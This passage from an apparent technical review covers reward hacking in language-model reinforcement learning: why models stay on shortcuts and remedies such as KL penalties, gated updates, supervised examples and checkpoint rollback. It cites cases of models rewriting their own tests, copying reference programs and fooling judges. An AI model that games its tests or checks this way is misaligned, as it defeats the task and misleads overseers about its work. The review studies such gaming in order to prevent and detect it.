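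A toolkit of tricks could also survive a correction, because training penalises only the ones that the model tries on the corrected tasks. If a new reward had an unfamiliar flaw, a reward-seeking model would look for it, whereas a model with a toolkit would exploit it only if a trick it had already learned happened to work.

A habit can also outlast its reward by getting into other training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward that was used to train a "Nerdy" personality and favoured metaphors about such creatures. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI later found many examples of it in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but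 GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

### Why the scheduling model did not recover

In the programming experiment, gaming faded because it no longer earned reward. In Denison and colleagues' experiment, it nearly vanished on the corrected tasks but persisted at a lower rate on other tasks. The scheduling model's failure differs from both. The answer reward covered every scheduling problem, but the model had no better strategy ready to replace the sorted list.

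The programming model still passed the complete tests 12% of the time at the end of its run with the flawed tests. If it solved every problem at that rate, a group of eight responses would contain at least one correct program 64% of the time. The corrected reward also gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, so an incomplete program that attempted the problem could receive a higher reward than one that gamed the tests. The scheduling model received no partial credit and probably produced too few correct counts to learn from.

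A model may also return to a shortcut that stopped earning reward if honest attempts earn too little. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model could rewrite the tests for its own programs. During the first ten or so updates, its programs usually failed even the rewritten tests, so it switched to trying to solve the problems. When that did not earn enough reward either, it went back to rewriting the tests, this time in a different way. Unlike the scheduling model, this model could switch strategies when one failed.

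How far a model has moved before the correction also seems to matter. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) updated a learned reward model over several rounds. Policies that had exploited the first version were hard to recover, while restarting from the original model each round led to less exploitation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic. These policies did nearly as well as possible, although the glucose policy got worse when training went on much longer. Their success supports the repaired rewards, but it doesn't show that those rewards would rescue a policy that had already settled on a shortcut, because the new policies had never learned the old shortcuts.

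## What else can free a model from a shortcut?

The most promising remedies for a model that no longer samples any correct answers are to show it correct answers or to return to an earlier version that still produced them. Other methods keep rare responses from disappearing or change how much each response counts in an update, but most of these need some correct answers. Nearly all the tests on language models applied the remedy before a shortcut had become dominant, so they measure prevention rather than recovery. The clearest tests of recovery used much smaller systems.

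### Keeping alternatives alive

An entropy bonus acts on saturation by rewarding the policy for spreading its probability over several responses. Training then maximises

expected reward + τ × entropy

where τ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the response's reward. This policy differs from the one that earns the most reward, as Garg and colleagues point out. When a policy is almost certain of the best response, moving a little probability elsewhere costs very little reward and gains more in entropy, so worse responses always keep some probability.

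The shift can be large when there are many wrong responses. If one response earns 1 and a million others earn 0, the best policy gives the correct response 99.8% of the time with τ = 0.05, but only 2.2% of the time with τ = 0.1. But a small τ gives little protection during a misleading warm-up. In the two-strategy model of the sorting run, a τ of 0.05 would let correct attempts fall to one in 485 million before the bonus balanced the sorting reward, while a τ of 0.2 would hold them at about 0.7%. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) found the same sensitivity when training a network to classify handwritten digits. Small bonuses made almost no difference, and large ones ruined accuracy by forcing too much randomness.

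The bonus could still help after a switch like the one in the sorting experiment. It can be calculated from the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it changes the policy even when every rollout earns zero. But it favours any kind of variety, and most ways of varying a response don't produce a schedule.

Clipping can hold back rare successes. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set factor, commonly 1.2. Training on one batch therefore does little to push a token from 1% past 1.2%, while a token already at 90% can never reach the limit. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a remedy called Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit so that unlikely tokens with a positive advantage can keep becoming more likely. Two related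 methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrain updates to tokens that are both likely and well rewarded, because these cause most of the loss of entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for random rewards, that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it, and finds the same pattern in training on mathematics.

Looser clipping helps a successful response become more common once the model has sampled it, but it cannot produce the first success. It also helps any other rare response that earns reward, including a new shortcut, become more common.

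The KL penalty preserves the alternatives that the starting model had. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(r/β)

Two responses with the same reward therefore keep the relative odds they had under the starting model. If the starting model wrote real rules four times as often as label lists on the train puzzles, the best penalised policy would too. But the penalty helps only if the starting model made some correct attempts. On the HAS programming puzzles, the starting model solved nothing in 128 tries, so a penalty would have had almost nothing to restore.

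*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested the formula on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. The checker accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer per problem. When each problem had a different planted answer, training without a penalty made the planted answers rarer than at the start, and accuracy reached 97.8%. With the penalty set to β = 0.3, the planted answers kept their original share of the rewarded responses, and accuracy was only 82.1%. So the penalty is useful when the starting model's mix of responses is better than the one training would reach.

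Results with larger models are also discouraging. In a programming experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the rate of gaming reached 49.8% without a penalty. A stronger penalty suppressed the gaming, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B, and the model gamed its judge about as much at every weight.

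*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a KL penalty can fail even when the reward is correct. In its example, the starting model needs at most six tries on average to produce the best response. Ordinary policy gradient then makes that response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. No KL weight both prevents this and lets training reach a nearly optimal policy, because a penalty weak enough to allow such a policy pulls the model back strongly only after the best response has almost vanished.

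If every rollout earns zero after a switch, the only gradient comes from the penalty. That gradient is tiny when correct attempts are rare, but Adam can enlarge it, so adding a penalty at that point may be worth trying. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tries this on a model stuck on a shortcut.

### Changing how much each response counts

Mei and Osband analyse a method that targets self-trapping, the delightful policy gradient. It multiplies each response's contribution to the update by a gate:

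gate = σ(advantage × surprise / η)

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the response's probability, so rare responses have high surprise. The sigmoid function σ turns large positive numbers into values near 1 and large negative numbers into values near 0, and η sets how sharply it moves between them. A rare success therefore gets almost full weight, a rare failure gets almost none, and a common response gets about half.

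The gate weakens the influence of the occasional bad responses that cause self-trapping. The table shows the gate's effect, with η = 1, on the earlier example of a policy that puts 98% of its probability on the second-best strategy.

| Strategy | Reward | Probability | Gate | Growth of logit, ordinary update | Growth of logit, gated update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.62 | +0.00107 | +0.00063 |
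| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.50 | +0.00686 | −0.00039 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.00793 | −0.00024 |

The best strategy now gains on the second-best from the start. For the limiting version of the method, which discards every response with a below-average reward, Mei and Osband prove that the policy leaves the neighbourhood of the trap, or the best strategy overtakes it, within a time of

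(4K / (Δ × ε)) × log(probability of the trap / probability of the best strategy)

K is the number of strategies, Δ is the reward gap between the best strategy and the trap, and ε is the total probability outside the trap at the start. The proof requires the best strategy to start with a probability of at least ε/K. The bound is logarithmic in the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas ordinary policy gradient can take exponentially long. But the bound also contains 1/ε, so it is still very large when the model almost always takes the shortcut.

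The gate would probably have done little for the scheduling model, because self-trapping played almost no part after the switch to the answer reward. In the two-strategy model, correct attempts that have become rare recover at almost the same speed with or without the gate. The gate also cannot strengthen a correct schedule that the model never samples.

Mei and Osband tested recovery directly. They trained a small network for between 1 and 10,000 steps to give every image of a handwritten digit the same label, then rewarded correct labels for another 10,000 steps. With ordinary policy gradient, the final error rose with the length of the first phase, but with the gated method it stayed about the same, averaged over 100 runs for each length. The design resembles the sorting switch, and the habit from the first phase was right for about a tenth of the images, much as the sorted list was right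 when no activities overlapped. But the network had only ten labels to choose from, so it could find a correct response by chance much more easily than a model could find a correct schedule.

In their example of a failure under shared parameters, one parameter sets how often the policy takes an action in two situations. The action earns 10 in one and loses 100 in the other, so the best policy never takes it. Ordinary policy gradient learns this. The version that discards below-average responses also discards the losses, and ends up taking the action one time in 11.

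In the experiment closest to language models, Osband trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to reverse sequences of symbols. The gated method made fewer errors than PPO and the ordinary gradient, and its lead grew on harder versions of the task. In *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, Osband (2026) notes that the gate misjudges rare actions whose rewards vary widely. None of these experiments used a pretrained language model, and Osband says it is an open question whether the method transfers to large-scale training.

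The alternate estimator of Garg and colleagues helps a saturated policy try other actions. The usual update changes every logit, but it almost vanishes when the policy is saturated. The alternate update changes only the logit of the sampled action, by the reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the average reward. If that estimate is accurate, both updates have the same effect on average, but noise in the reward makes the logits drift under the alternate update, which eventually lets the policy sample other actions. A baseline that is too high also helps, because it lowers the logit of whatever action the policy samples, which evens out the probabilities. Larger batches weaken the effect of the noise but not that of the high baseline.

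Garg and colleagues tested this on choices among three actions and on other reinforcement learning tasks, including some with saturated policies, so their results concern recovery. They did not use language models, and the estimator would need changes to work with GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, a checker gives each one a reward of exactly zero, without noise, so the group's average and the alternate update are also zero. A trainer could set the baseline higher, but that would push the model away from everything it writes, which made responses degenerate in one of the star-graph runs.

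### Showing the model correct answers

Supervised fine-tuning can raise the probability of a correct answer that the model would otherwise never sample. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks that require a model to call several software tools in the right order. The reward was 1 for a fully correct sequence and 0 for anything else. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved by two small models.

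| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 12.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) alone | 0 | 1.5 |
| Supervised examples alone | 16.75 | 20 |
| Supervised examples, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| GRPO interleaved with correct solutions | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| The same, plus written analyses of errors | 25.75 | 19.5 |

In the interleaved runs, the researchers paused reinforcement learning to collect the tasks where every sampled attempt had failed, then fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to those tasks. In the last row, the model also learned from GPT-5 mini's analyses of its attempts, so some of the gain may come from a stronger model's help. For Qwen2.5, most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the supervised examples, and adding GRPO afterwards raised the score by only half a point.

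Mixing correct behaviour into the GRPO groups did not work. With one correct solution among every eight rollouts, Qwen2.5 scored 1.5, and with hints for two of the eight it scored zero. Hao and colleagues suggest that the added responses differed too much from what the model would have written. They also note that the usual learning rate for reinforcement learning may be too low for such examples, and their separate supervised phases used a rate ten times as high.

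By the end of the collapse, the model wrote only the marker that opens a tool call, followed at once by the marker that ends its turn. This output earned no reward, so the collapse was not gaming. The scheduling model likewise kept giving an answer that no longer earned reward after the switch. Hao and colleagues found that the collapsed model had largely kept its ability to use tools. On another set of tasks, which used a different format for tool calls, it scored 24.75, compared with 26.0 for the untrained model. When the same tasks used the format from training, it scored zero.

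If the sorting warm-up also hid an ability without destroying it, a few worked schedules might restore it quickly. The tool-use results are evidence only that supervised phases can prevent collapse, since the researchers began those phases early in training and did not apply them to a collapsed model.

The two interleaved versions of Qwen2.5 also became tied to the format of their examples, and scored only 8.75 and 12.0 on the tasks with the unfamiliar format. The examples must also be free of cheating. In the Countdown experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, a few of the example solutions cheated, and all the models learned to exploit the test within 100 updates of reinforcement learning.

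### Going back to an earlier version

A trainer who has saved copies of a model can return to one from before the shortcut took over and continue with the corrected reward. The model then makes correct attempts again, but it loses everything it has learned since that copy. In the sorting experiment, going back from update 30 to update 10 would have lost only 20 updates, and the model with ten warm-up updates recovered. Xu's video model also responded better when the correction started from earlier saved versions. The trainer should restore the optimizer's earlier state too, because Adam keeps running averages of past gradients that would otherwise keep pushing the model towards the shortcut for a while.

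If no earlier version of the model could do the task, training may need to start from a stronger model. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. Its own programs usually failed, so the copies were probably the only responses that earned any reward. The researchers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model to prevent this. That model also found a shortcut, rewriting only the trivial parts of a program, so they had to tighten the checker.

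Resetting the reference model moves the anchor of the KL penalty to a recent copy of the policy and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that in long runs, the accumulated distance from a fixed reference can dominate the objective after a few hundred steps and stall learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reset both the reference and the optimizer when programming scores suddenly dropped or the KL divergence jumped, which made further progress possible. In that case, the model recovered from unstable training rather than from a known shortcut.

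Huang and colleagues prove that repeated resets can also keep correct answers from disappearing. Each stage uses a strong penalty, so the policy moves only a short way, but ten stages with β = 1 allow as much total change as one stage with β = 0.1. On most prompts, the policy stays at least half as likely as the starting model to give a best response.

This guarantee assumes that the reward is correct. During the sorting warm-up, every reset would have made a more saturated policy the new reference, removing the pull towards the original model. A trainer who distrusts the reward therefore has a reason to keep the original model as the reference. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resets led to policies on which a learned reward model was more accurate. The paper's main method steers training towards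 regions where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward. It worked better than a KL penalty and prevented models from gaming a judge on mathematics problems.

Training can also sample from a mixture of the current model and a frozen earlier one. *Complementing reinforcement learning with SFT through logit averaging in the post training* (Gan and Zhu, 2026) averages the logits of a frozen supervised model with those of the model in training and draws each token from the result. In the two-strategy model, if the odds of a correct attempt are one to a million under the trained policy and even under the frozen model, averaging the two models' logits equally raises the trained policy's odds to one to 1,000. A batch of 2,048 rollouts would then contain about two correct attempts. Gan and Zhu compared the method with KL-penalised GRPO on three sets of problems and three model sizes,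 and its accuracy was similar or higher in every comparison. But they did not start from a model with a shortcut, and they measured the accuracy of the mixture, so a user would have to run both models to get the same results.

### Warning signs

It helps to notice a shortcut early, because going back is easiest when little has been lost. Most of the signs are ambiguous. Response length fell when one model learned to fool its judge but grew when another learned to pad its solutions. On the subsequence puzzle, length and entropy both fell sharply without a loss of accuracy, so a drop in either doesn't by itself show that a model has stopped doing the task.

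The share of groups in which all rewards are equal is easy to track. With rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of eight responses, it is about 0.8% when half the responses earn reward, 43% when 90% do and 92% when 99% do. During a partial-reward phase, a high share shows that nearly all responses are of one kind, but not whether that kind is good. After a switch to the full reward, a high share of groups with only zeros is more worrying. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that such groups provide no learning signal.

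Some runs show more specific signs. Before the tool-use model collapsed, Hao and colleagues saw stray tool-call markers in its ordinary replies. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of the weight updates changed much more in runs that learned a shortcut than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions taken from a clean run delayed the shortcut, but this requires a clean run.

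The most direct way to detect a shortcut is to measure performance on the real task without counting it towards the reward. This need not require extra sampling. During the sorting warm-up, for example, the checker could have compared each of the 2,048 responses per update with the correct schedule. The standard error would have been about three percentage points at most, so a fall in correct schedules from 30% to 10% would have been visible at once. The check has to run every few updates because a shortcut can take over within about eight steps, as it did in Xu's video model.
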